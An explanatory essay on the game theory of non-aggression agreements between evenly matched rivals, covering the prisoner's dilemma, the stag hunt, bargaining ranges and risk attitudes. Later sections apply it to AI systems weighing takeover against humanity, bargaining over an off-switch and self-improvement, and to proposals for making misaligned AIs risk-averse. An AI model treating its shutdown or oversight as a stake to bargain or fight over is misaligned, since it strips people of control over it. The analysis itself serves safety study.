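# Mutual Non-Aggression Agreements Between Roughly Equal Agents, and How They Differ from Altruism

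## Two rivals, one pool of resources and the option of takeover

In a mutual non-aggression agreement, each of several rivals gives up trying to seize everything, on condition that the others do the same. The agreement may be a signed treaty or a tacit habit of restraint that each side keeps up because the other does. The rivals do not have to like each other or share any goals. Two states that both claim a valley may split it simply because each expects to do worse by fighting for all of it. This is instrumental cooperation, in which each side holds back because doing so serves its own goals, whatever they are. Altruism means giving weight to another's good for its own sake, and an agent could keep a non-aggression agreement for centuries without being at all altruistic.

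This reasoning predates the mathematics now used to describe it. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described people without a government who attack one another partly from fear that the other will attack first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents this as strategic logic, in which a small doubt about the other person is enough to make striking first look prudent, even if neither is wicked. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke a promise. States have no such ruler, and the economist Thomas Schelling took up their case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack." The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two sides that both know war is costly do not settle beforehand. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, extended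 this idea from states to groups with opposed values, including groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human labor across much of the economy. Jesse Clifton and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, later asked whether very capable AI systems would find ways out of conflicts that harm all of them. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied the theory of war to conflict between humanity and AI systems, which he has also studied with the legal scholar Peter Salib.

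### The pool and the agents

Suppose two agents, A and B, each hold half of a pool of resources worth 100. Their goals conflict, and each would use the other's half differently if it could. Either may attempt a takeover, which means acting to gain lasting control of the whole pool and leave the rival unable to resist. If they fight, the winner gets all 100 and the loser gets nothing, but both also lose 10 each, whoever wins. This loss is the cost of conflict. The figure is arbitrary, but it represents real losses such as casualties, wrecked infrastructure and resources spent on weapons instead of the agents' goals. A and B are evenly matched, so each has a win probability of one half in an open fight.

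The agents in this kind of story are usually states. Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, but acknowledges that leaders sometimes enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. In that case, the agent who decides does not bear the loss of 10, so the arithmetic below does not apply to that agent. The agents can also be two AI systems with different goals, or factions within one society, as in Tomasik's essay, where supporters of two ideologies compete to decide what becomes of the natural world.

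Goldstein restricts the pairing of humanity with AI systems to systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate the decisions of others and plan around them, and have roughly human-level power. AI systems have no government that could declare war or sign a treaty, but he argues that they might come to form one, perhaps through online polling, pooled funds and mutual protection schemes. He also argues that a war does not require a government, since most wars today are civil wars. The party on the AI side could be one very powerful system acting alone, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation of different systems under some common structure. Goldstein holds that the structure of the game matters more than which of these is playing it. That seems right for working out whether a fight is worth it, but less so for promises, because a treaty with a swarm is reliable only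 to the extent that the swarm can control its members.

### What the numbers measure

A payoff is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the outcome can be money, winning or feeling guilt, and the theory considers only how the players value it. Many theorists go further and follow the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 defined "utility" without reference to psychology, as whatever an agent's behavior consistently tends to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory can therefore count a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as a player.

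So nothing here assumes selfishness. Suppose A wants the whole pool for building hospitals, B wants it for preserving forests, and neither would keep any of it for itself. Every number in this section still applies, because each values its own plan for the pool and not the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the general point that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually. The payoffs do have to include everything each agent cares about, though. If A also cared about B's losses, A's numbers would already include that concern, and A and B would be playing a different game.

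For gambles the theory needs one more idea. The expected utility of an act is the average of the payoffs it might lead to, with each payoff weighted by its probability, and expected utility theory tells an agent to choose the act for which that average is highest. In an open fight A has an even chance of ending with 100 − 10 = 90 and an even chance of ending with 0 − 10 = −10. The expected utility of the fight is therefore

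0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40,

which is less than the 50 that A already holds. Goldstein gets the same figure from a slightly different setup, in which war destroys a fifth of the pool and the winner takes what remains: 0.5 × 80 = 40.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that resources and utility are the same thing, so that the hundredth unit is worth as much to A as the first. This is not true for many agents. The second is that A should choose the option with the highest average payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, among the main challenges to it.

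### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Peace looks better for A than an open fight, since it gives A a sure 50 rather than an average of 40. But A may hope to do better by catching B unprepared. What each agent should do then depends on what the other will do, and game theory is the study of such choices.

Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player.

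The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested a game of this form on two colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both serve less time if both keep silent than if both confess. To put A and B in the same position, suppose that an agent who attacks while the other is holding back wins 70 percent of the time. The attacker then expects 70 − 10 = 60 and the victim 30 − 10 = 20. A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

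| | B refrains | B attempts takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A attempts takeover** | 60, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B refrains, A gets 60 by attacking and 50 by refraining. If B attacks, A gets 40 by attacking and 20 by refraining. Attacking therefore strictly dominates refraining. B can reason the same way, so both attack and get 40 each, when they could have had 50. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work.

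Talking first does not help. If A believes B's promise to hold back, A has a chance to take over, and if A does not believe it, A has to protect itself. Promises that nothing enforces are called cheap talk. Letting B watch A move first does not help either. After seeing A refrain, B still prefers 60 to 50, and A can foresee this.

Suppose surprise gives a smaller advantage, so that an agent who attacks while the other holds back wins only 58 percent of the time. If nothing else changes, the attacker can expect 48 and the victim 32.

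| | B refrains | B attempts takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 50, 50 | 32, 48 |
| **A attempts takeover** | 48, 32 | 40, 40 |

This is a stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer if each stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) assigns each hunter a payoff of 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. A stag hunt has two Nash equilibria. A's best reply is to refrain if B refrains and to attack if B attacks, so both peace and war can sustain themselves.

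Both agents prefer the peaceful equilibrium but can still fail to reach it. If A thinks B is as likely to attack as not, refraining is worth 41 on average and attacking is worth 44, so a cautious A attacks. With these payoffs, A must be more than 80 percent confident that B will refrain before refraining is the better choice. (For Skyrms's hunters the figure is 75 percent.) Attack is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one a player would choose if it had no idea what the other would do. Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better outcome but need a measure of trust to do so. This trust is only a belief about what the other agent will do, and A can hold it without any goodwill toward B.

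Showing restraint also works differently in a stag hunt. If B sees A refrain, B refrains too because it prefers 50 to 48, so players who move one after the other should have no trouble. This remedy fits takeover badly because refraining, unlike a hunt, has no end. Even if B sees A hold back today, it can't be certain that A will hold back tomorrow.

Authors disagree about which of the two games real rivals play. Tomasik says that a race to control the first AGI amounts to a prisoner's dilemma played once, though with many smaller choices along the way. Fearon, in a note on surprise attack, likens pre-emption to a stag hunt and records a dispute about it. Schelling thought that mutual fear might keep even rational agents from the better outcome, while the political scientist Robert Powell argued that no such spiral of fear exists between rational adversaries. Goldstein uses the stag hunt for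 a later choice, when a war has already started and each side must decide whether to keep it limited. The two tables above differ only in how much an agent gains by surprise, so the disagreement is in good part about facts, and the answer may well vary from one pair of rivals to the next.

What two rivals need for a non-aggression agreement depends on whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Some critics of the prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation, including the economist Ken Binmore, complain that its problem has no solution, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game. Agents in that position have to change the payoffs before an agreement can hold, for instance by making surprise attacks less useful or increasing the penalty for betrayal. Agents in a stag hunt only need good enough reason to expect restraint from each other, and can leave the payoffs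 as they are.

### Two questions about peace

Whether A and B can live side by side thus depends on whether peace is better for both of them than fighting, and whether each can rely on the other to keep it.

In both tables, each agent gets 50 from peace and 40 from an open fight. In the prisoner's dilemma, this shared benefit is not enough to secure peace, because neither agent can rely on the other. Being able to rely on the other agent is also not enough if peace does not benefit both. If A would rather gamble for the whole pool than keep half of it, B's perfect trustworthiness will not stop A from attacking.

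Fearon argued that earlier work on war confused these matters. Scholars explained wars by showing that a leader could reasonably expect to gain from fighting, or that nothing prevented an attack. He thought neither explanation was enough, because under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides prefer to a fight, and a theory of war has to explain why they failed to reach it. He found two convincing reasons. The first is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it, so they may be unable to find the settlement. The second is that they can find it, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later, and the other knows this. He accepted a third possible reason, that some stakes cannot be divided, but thought it weaker because rivals can usually add side payments or take turns.

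Goldstein applies Fearon's two main reasons for war to humanity and AI systems. The first is private information, which bears on whether peace is better for both. Each agent acts on its own estimate of its chances of winning, so two agents who each overrate themselves may both reject an equal split that would have served them well. The second is the incentive to break a settlement, which bears on whether the agents can rely on each other. It can lead to war even between agents who agree exactly about the odds.

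## When a sure share beats an attempt to take everything

An equal split gives A and B 50 each, while each expects only 40 from an open fight. Bargaining theory describes the many other divisions of the pool that would also leave both better off than fighting.

### The bargaining range

Treat the pool as 1. Let p be A's win probability, and let a and b be the costs of conflict to A and B as fractions of the pool. If they fight, A gets everything with probability p, gets nothing otherwise, and pays a in either case. The fight is therefore worth p − a to A and, by the same reasoning, 1 − p − b to B. Now consider a settlement that gives A a share x and leaves B the rest. A prefers it to fighting if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + b. So both prefer any share for A between

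p − a and p + b.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total amount the fight would waste. With p = 0.5 and costs of 10 each on a pool of 100, the range runs from 40 to 60. Fearon gives the example of two people who can share $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. The fight is worth $30 to each of them, so in whole dollars both gain from any split between $31 and $69.

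In Goldstein's setup, war destroys a fraction d of the pool. A will settle only for more than p(1 − d), and B will let A have up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the share B expects to get from war.) If war destroys a fifth of the pool and the odds are even, the range is again 40 to 60.

The range moves with the balance of strength. If A's win probability rises to 0.7, the range becomes 60 to 80, and A would rather fight than keep 50. B can avoid war by offering A 60, which leaves B with 40 instead of the 20 it would expect from fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that in this model B should always make the concession, however large it is. B only has to match what A expects from fighting, and B then keeps everything the fight would have destroyed.

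Powell also thinks this explanation gives an odd account of 1939. By that summer Britain was increasingly sure of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it. If ignorance of each other's demands were the only obstacle to peace, better knowledge should have made a deal easier. Powell concludes that something else can prevent a settlement, and the obstacle he examines is that one side cannot rely on the other's promises.

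The costs a and b are also relative to the size of the prize. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither would suffer much damage. But if a fight destroys 10 units on each side and the pool contains 10,000, the range is only 49.9 to 50.1 percent. A settlement still exists, but a small error about the odds could easily make the rivals miss it. This is a problem for any argument that rivals will compromise because the prize is enormous.

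### How good the odds have to be

The bargaining range takes the odds as fixed and gives the shares that A would accept. It is often more useful to fix A's share and find the odds at which a takeover attempt becomes worthwhile. If A's win probability is p, the attempt is worth p × victory + (1 − p) × failure. This is more than peace offers when

p > (peace − failure) / (victory − failure).

For A, peace is worth 50, victory 90 and failure −10, so attacking beats peace only if A's chance of winning is above 60/100, or 0.60. At even odds, A should leave B alone. The surprise attacker who wins 70 percent of the time is above this threshold and so faces a prisoner's dilemma, while the one who wins 58 percent of the time is below it and so faces a stag hunt.

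Now suppose failure is worth −100, because the winner might destroy the loser or wreck things the loser values outside the pool. The threshold rises to 150/190, or about 0.79, and the value of an attempt at even odds falls from 40 to −5. Even the attacker with a 70 percent chance of success does better to hold back, as long as B does too.

A's payoff from peace matters as much as its loss in defeat. The table gives the threshold for three values of peace, with victory worth 90 in each case.

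| Value of peace to A | Failure worth −10 | Failure worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| **30** | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| **50** | 0.60 | 0.79 |

An agent that gets nothing from peace should attempt a takeover with a one-in-ten chance of success if it would lose only 10 by failing. Its rival could deter it with a much harsher penalty, which raises the chance of success needed to justify an attempt to 0.53. In this example, giving the agent half the pool deters it slightly more, raising that threshold to 0.60.

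How bad failure would be also matters only in proportion to how likely it is. At even odds, lowering the value of failure from −10 to −100 reduces the expected value of an attempt by 45. For an agent with a 95 percent chance of winning, the reduction is only 4.5, which won't change its decision.

An agent with more to fear from defeat is more willing to settle but also easier to exploit, so the settlement can be unfair. If winning is worth 90 to both A and B, but defeat is worth −100 to A and only −10 to B, then at even odds A expects −5 from a fight and B expects 40. A would accept a share of zero, and B can hold out for almost the whole pool.

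### Known odds and unknown odds

Uncertain odds can mean that A knows its chance of winning and the chance is less than 1, as with a bet on a fair coin. They can also mean that A does not know its chance and thinks it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Economists call a known chance risk, and an unknown one ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty, among other names. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) treats these names for the unknown chance as interchangeable.

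A has to account for the chance of losing a fight, but that risk alone does not favor peace. If fighting used no resources and did no damage, an even chance of winning all 100 units would be worth 50 to A, the same as a sure half, assuming A values each unit equally.

Ambiguity makes no difference to an agent that maximizes expected utility and has to choose now. Suppose A thinks its true chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. A fight is worth 20 in the first case and 60 in the second, so its expected value is 40, the same as if A knew its chance was 0.5. The value of a fight rises linearly with the chance of winning, so only the average of the possible chances matters.

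Some agents dislike unknown odds more than known ones. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such agents, called maxmin expected utility. The agent rates each act by its expected utility under the least favorable probability it takes seriously, then picks the act with the highest rating. If A and B both think that A's chance of winning lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, A judges the fight as if the chance were 0.3, and B judges it as if the chance were 0.7. Each then expects 20 from fighting, and the bargaining range grows from 40–60 to 20–80.

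Ambiguity about a fight's outcome favors peace only if refraining is safe. When A can't tell whether B will attack, the outcome of refraining is ambiguous too. In the stag hunt, A's worst expected payoff is 32 if it refrains and 40 if it attacks, so a cautious agent following the maxmin rule attacks. Other rules, including several cited in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024), also give weight to the best case, and an agent following one of them might find ambiguous odds attractive. Whether ambiguity favors restraint depends on the agent's rule and on whether the rival's behavior is as uncertain as the fight.

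Bas and Schub (2016) argue in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states, on average, act more cautiously when a war's outcome is harder to predict. Their measure of uncertainty covers other states that might join a war as well as the two in dispute. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?*, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 percent as this uncertainty rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with other factors held constant. The regional results showed the same pattern, though some were not statistically significant. The measure is highest when many states have similar power, which could mean that everyone knows the odds are close to even or that nobody can estimate them. The finding therefore does not separate risk from ambiguity.

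### Waiting to learn before attacking

The spread of A's beliefs matters again if A can find out more before it decides. Suppose A will learn whether its true chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.7, while B keeps to the equal split. A keeps its 50 if the chance is 0.3 and attacks if it is 0.7, expecting 60. Waiting to find out is worth 55 on average, compared with 50 for promising never to attack and 40 for attacking at once.

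B gets 50 when A holds back and an expected 20 when A attacks, for an average of 35. B therefore loses 15 on average, of which 5 goes to A and 10 is wasted in fighting. If B can also learn the odds and attack when they favor B, one of them always attacks and both are back to an average of 40.

A may also postpone an attack it would otherwise make in order to learn more about its chance of success. Suppose A thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.84. The average is 0.62, just above the threshold, and attacking at once is worth 52. If A waits until it learns which is true, it keeps 50 in the bad case and expects 74 in the good one, for an average of 62. A should wait if it loses little by waiting, since it can attack later but can't undo a failed attempt. An observer might mistake this delay for a non-aggression agreement, when A is only gathering information.

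An equal split still holds after A and B learn A's true chance of winning only if that chance is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it could be either 0.3 or 0.7, no fixed division is safe, because the bargaining range is 20 to 40 in the first case and 60 to 80 in the second. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) studies this problem with a government that offers resources to rebels before the rebels' strength changes at random. Once uncertainty is high enough, the government stops making offers that would guarantee peace, and any further uncertainty makes war more likely. This result is consistent with the rule that only the average matters, because the rebels choose after they learn the odds.

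A and B could avoid the problem by adjusting the division. If both see that A's chance is now 0.7, B can hand over another 10 and neither has to fight. That works only if they agree on A's new chance and B does not fear a further demand the next day.

Waiting is risky, since a rival may grow stronger or strike in the meantime. Tomasik compares the decision with that of a startup's founders, who can sell now or hold out for a higher price. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was less than that. Tomasik would still hold out in some cases. For example, he thinks the movement to reduce wild animal suffering should not settle early for too little, because it is small now but may grow a great deal.

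### What the argument assumes

The case for a settlement rests on four premises:

1. Fighting wastes something.
2. The rivals can divide the pool, or find a substitute for dividing it.
3. They agree on the odds.
4. Each can rely on the other to keep its promise.

The first two establish that some division is better for both than fighting. The rivals need the third to find it and the fourth to keep it. (Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble.)

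The first premise has to account for what peace wastes. Suppose A and B must each spend 12 on weapons and guards to stop the other from attacking, but a winner would not need them. Peace is then worth 38 to each, and an open fight is worth 40. Powell describes a state that fights for this reason, because permanently deterring its rival would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) likewise includes the resources used to maintain peace among the mechanisms that can lead rational actors to fight. So the premise should be that fighting wastes more than peace does over the whole period that the agents care about.

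### Prizes that nobody can split

Suppose A and B want a throne that only one of them can occupy. The bargaining range still runs from 40 to 60, but the only possible shares are 0 and 100, which are both outside it. This matters only when fighting does fairly little damage to each side. If a fight did 60 worth of damage to each of them, its value at even odds would be −10, and either would rather let the other have the throne.

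Fearon supports his doubts about such cases with examples of side payments. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also settle a dispute by chance, as Mafia bosses apparently did when they avoided expensive wars among themselves by using lotteries to decide which family got a construction contract. A dispute over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but Fearon accepts that custom and domestic politics made this unworkable. He adds that nationalism made territory much harder to trade than in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In his view, the obstacle to a compromise is usually domestic politics and seldom the nature of what is in dispute.

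Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War over a throne is already a lottery, in which A wins with probability p and both sides suffer losses from fighting. A and B could agree to toss a coin instead, and each would expect 50 rather than the 40 they expect from fighting. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway.

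After the toss, the loser has nothing and would expect 40 from a fight, so it has a strong reason to break its word. Powell therefore classes the problem as one of commitment. He seems right about the logic, but indivisibility still makes peace harder, because a lottery for a single prize leaves the loser with nothing to lose by fighting. When A and B can divide a pool equally, each gets more than an open fight would bring, so both have something to lose by starting one.

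Some prizes are hard to split because of how people think about them. Powell cites work by Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as indivisible, and by Goddard, who argues that the claims each side makes while bargaining make land seem indivisible. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to trade one sacred value for another, so a deal of that kind may still be possible.

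AI Safety Book's *Conflict* lists indivisible stakes among the factors that could turn AI agents against each other or against humans. Goldstein offers two possible examples, an AI system's right to improve itself and an off-switch that humans could use on it. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would allow a limited increase in power. In principle, though, the parties could cap the improvement or restrict who may use the switch. These disputes are so hard because any division changes the odds in a later fight, which again raises the problem of whether the stronger side would keep to the deal.

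### Gains from wanting different things

So far, A and B gain from peace only what a fight would have wasted. Tomasik describes another source of gain. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 percent chance of controlling the first AGI and imposing its values. Total victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so each side expects 50 from the race.

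The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then offer to remove the 60 percent of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. They could also add lifelike robots or simulated animals that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this outcome at 60. Both then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50, even though his example includes no losses from conflict.

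The figure of 60 is invented, and some ecologists would reject the robots. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would be less satisfied with "robot beasties" than with real predators in his woods. But the mechanism is ordinary trade, in which each side gives up what it values least. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants to fill the universe with paperclips and needs planets for their metal, while another wants to fill it with flourishing minds and needs stars for their energy. Both gain if the first trades its stars for the second's planets.

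The gain disappears when the goals are completely exclusive. A faction that values every unit equally is indifferent between a two-thirds chance of winning the whole pool and a sure two-thirds of it. Tomasik acknowledges this in a note. Any loss from fighting would then make the faction prefer a settlement, as it does for A and B.

### Whether shares follow power

According to Tomasik, each side's share in such a compromise depends mainly on its probability of winning if it kept fighting. That probability reflects money, political support, culture, technology and room for growth. He accepts that this conflicts with common ideas of fairness and democracy, but sees no way around it. An agent may give every creature equal weight in its own values, but the more powerful side will still get more of what it wants.

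He credits Fearon with the same observation, that states with perfect information should settle at roughly their chances of winning. Fearon's result is looser. It puts A's share between p − a and p + b, so the costs determine how far from p the share may fall. When A's win probability is 0.7, a share of 61 and a share of 79 both beat fighting, and choosing between them requires a further rule.

One such rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect from fighting. Tomasik applies it to ecologists with an 80 percent chance of winning and welfarists with a 20 percent chance, assuming a particular curve of possible compromises. The result is worth about 88 to the ecologists, 8 more than they would expect from fighting, and about 34 to the welfarists, 14 more than they would expect from fighting.

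The choice of rule also affects how strong each side tries to become. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that each put some of their resources into weapons and then contest the rest. Each country's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons. If the countries expect war and neither is short of resources, each spends a quarter of their combined resources on arms, so half of the total is gone before the fighting starts.

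Countries usually arm less under a peaceful settlement, but how much less depends on the rule for dividing the surplus. Garfinkel and Syropoulos compare Nash bargaining with an equal split and with equal sacrifice, under which each side falls equally short of the best it could hope for. The less a rule responds to what each side could get by fighting, the less the countries arm. When the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other two rules allows peace with no arms, while Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. When those gains are small, all three rules lead to arming, and equal sacrifice leaves both countries best off.

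This complicates Tomasik's claim. If A and B divided the pool strictly in proportion to their weapons, and had nothing to gain from trade, each would have the same reason to arm as if it expected war. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, they would spend half their resources on weapons they never used. Rivals who foresee this have a selfish reason to agree on a rule that gives less weight to power.

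## How the value of extra resources changes the choice

The calculations so far treat every unit of the pool as equally valuable to the agent that gets it. Many agents value the first units most, and a few value the last units most. Both patterns change the choice between a sure share and a gamble, even if fighting wastes no resources.

### Three agents facing the same gamble

If conflict uses up no resources, peace gives A 50, victory gives 100 and defeat gives nothing. If having no resources has zero utility, A should attempt a takeover when its probability of winning is greater than the utility of 50 divided by the utility of 100.

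Suppose the pool is 100 units and A's utility is the square root of its share. Half the pool is worth 7.07 and all of it is worth 10, so A should attack only if its chance of winning is above 7.07/10, or about 0.71. If utility equals the share itself, the threshold is 50/100, or 0.50. If utility is the square of the share, half the pool is worth 2,500 and all of it is worth 10,000, so the threshold falls to 0.25.

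The last column of the table gives the guaranteed share that each agent values as much as a 50% chance of getting everything. For the square-root agent, all 100 units have a utility of 10, so the gamble has an expected utility of 5, which is the utility of 25 guaranteed units.

| Utility of a share x | Utility of 50 | Utility of 100 | Attempt threshold | Sure share worth an even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
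| **√x** | 7.07 | 10 | 0.71 | 25 |
| **x** | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| **x²** | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 70.7 |

The square-root agent is risk-averse, because each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. This gives it a second reason to prefer peace, besides the waste of fighting. Two evenly matched square-root agents would both prefer any split between 25–75 and 75–25 to a fight that destroyed nothing.

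Mild risk aversion doesn't make an agent content with a small share, though. If the square-root agent gets only 1 percent of the pool, its threshold for attacking drops to a 10 percent chance of winning. But if an agent wants only 10 units and already has them for certain, attacking isn't worthwhile at any chance of winning below 100 percent.

### Two sources of gain

Tomasik graphs the choice between fighting and compromise, with the value each side gets on its own axis. A straight line joins total victory for the deep ecologists to total victory for the animal welfarists, and each point on it shows what the two sides expect from a fight at given odds. The possible compromises form a curve that bulges above this line, so whatever the odds, some compromise is better for both sides than fighting.

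He expects this bulge whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites, because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first. Two different things can produce the bulge.

One reason sharing can beat fighting is that each agent may have diminishing returns to resources. If A and B want the same resource and both have square-root utility, with total victory set at 100, then half the pool gives each of them a utility of about 71, while an even fight gives each an expected utility of 50. Both gain by sharing even though they want exactly the same thing.

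The other is a difference in what the agents want, as in Tomasik's trade of stars for planets. Suppose the pool holds 50 of each. A values a planet at 1.6 and a star at 0.4, B values them the other way round, and both have linear utility, so neither minds a gamble. If they split both types evenly, each gets 50, which is also the expected value of an even fight. If A takes the planets and B the stars, each gets 80, and neither should attack unless its chance of winning is above 0.80.

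Real compromises often work like this within a single dispute. In one of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its machines with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want the algorithm banned. The legislature lets the company use it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company gives up the uses it values least, and the campaigners prevent most of the suffering.

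Even direct opponents may share another interest. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should stop some of the spending that cancels out and give the money to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. The balance between the two sides would stay the same.

### When the pool is about to grow

In a 2018 talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very large future gains make sharing a better choice than fighting. If advanced technology multiplies the resources available to everyone, a secure share could give each party most of what it wants, and fighting for the rest would risk a great deal to gain little.

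The argument is strongest for agents whose returns diminish steeply. Suppose A has 1 unit and values resources by their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. A can accept half of a future pool or gamble on all of it. If the gamble fails, A keeps only its 1 unit. For a pool of 4 units, A does better by gambling only if its chance of success is above 0.50. That threshold rises to 0.90 for a pool of 1,000 and to 0.95 for a pool of a million.

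Growth never pushes the threshold above 0.71 for the square-root agent or 0.50 for the linear agent. A linear agent may even become harder to restrain, because the damage from a fight shrinks relative to the prize. So Drexler's argument needs a premise about what the parties want as well as one about how many resources there will be.

### Goals that resist a settlement

Some agents get nothing from a partial victory. Suppose A wants to remove every predator from the wild and regards 99 percent success as failure. Its threshold is zero when fighting uses up no resources, so only the penalty for a failed attempt can deter it. No division of the wilderness will satisfy A, but A and B could draw lots if the loser would abide by the result. If A's demand covers only the predators, B could instead give up all of them and keep everything else.

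Increasing returns can make an agent prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, half of it for certain is worth M²/4, while an even chance of all of it is worth M²/2, so the agent prefers the gamble. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare, which makes increasing returns less of an obstacle than they seem, but warns against ignoring them.

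This agent can still settle in several situations. At even odds of winning a fight, it needs at least 70.7 units out of 100 to settle, and a rival with square-root utility would accept 25, so any share for the first agent between 70.7 and 75 suits both. Trade can also make a settlement possible. If the agent's utility is the square of the total value of its planets and stars, a deal that gives it 80 out of 100 raises the chance of winning it would need before choosing to fight to 0.64. Two such agents who want the same matter can't both have 70.7, but each would still prefer an equal split if fighting would destroy more than 29 percent of the pool. If fighting would destroy less than that, they would have to draw lots to settle.

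Spite means counting the other side's loss as a gain. Suppose the linear agents again have even odds and a loss of 10 each from conflict, but A now values each unit B loses as much as a unit it gains itself. B's loss of 10 then cancels A's own, so A will accept no less than 50, instead of 40. B would still give A up to 60 rather than fight, so the bargaining range is 50 to 60. Because spite raises the minimum A will accept, A has a motive to exaggerate it.

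When both agents are spiteful, the range of divisions they would both accept instead of fighting can disappear. If each values the other's loss half as much as its own gain, the range runs from 46.7 to 53.3. If each values the two equally, only 50 remains, and neither gains anything by keeping the peace. If each values the other's loss more than its own gain, each minds its own damage from a fight less than it enjoys the other's, and no division prevents a fight.

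Sacred values raise a different difficulty, because the concessions can't be measured in a common unit. Tomasik notes that these values appear in modern disputes, such as the one over Iran's nuclear program, as well as in disputes over holy land. Trading one sacred value for another may still settle a dispute. For example, a government that has refused any sum of money might give up its claim to a shrine in return for a formal apology.

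### Which kind of agent an AI system would be

In an abstract for a conference on artificial general intelligence, Carl Shulman argued that AI systems with very different utility functions would be risk-averse over resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. Such a system would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very confident of winning a conflict.

The exceptions may matter a good deal. An AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can turn each unit of resources into the same number of them, values every extra unit equally. If it has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it trying. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, responds to this worry by proposing to train AI systems to be risk-averse over resources, so that a misaligned system (one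 with goals its developers did not intend) would prefer to take a modest payment rather than attempt a takeover. Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed related ideas in earlier work, as did Joe Carlsmith in 2025.

Forethought recommends a form called constant absolute risk aversion, in which the agent's attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich it becomes. In the main example, the utility of w dollars is

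u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

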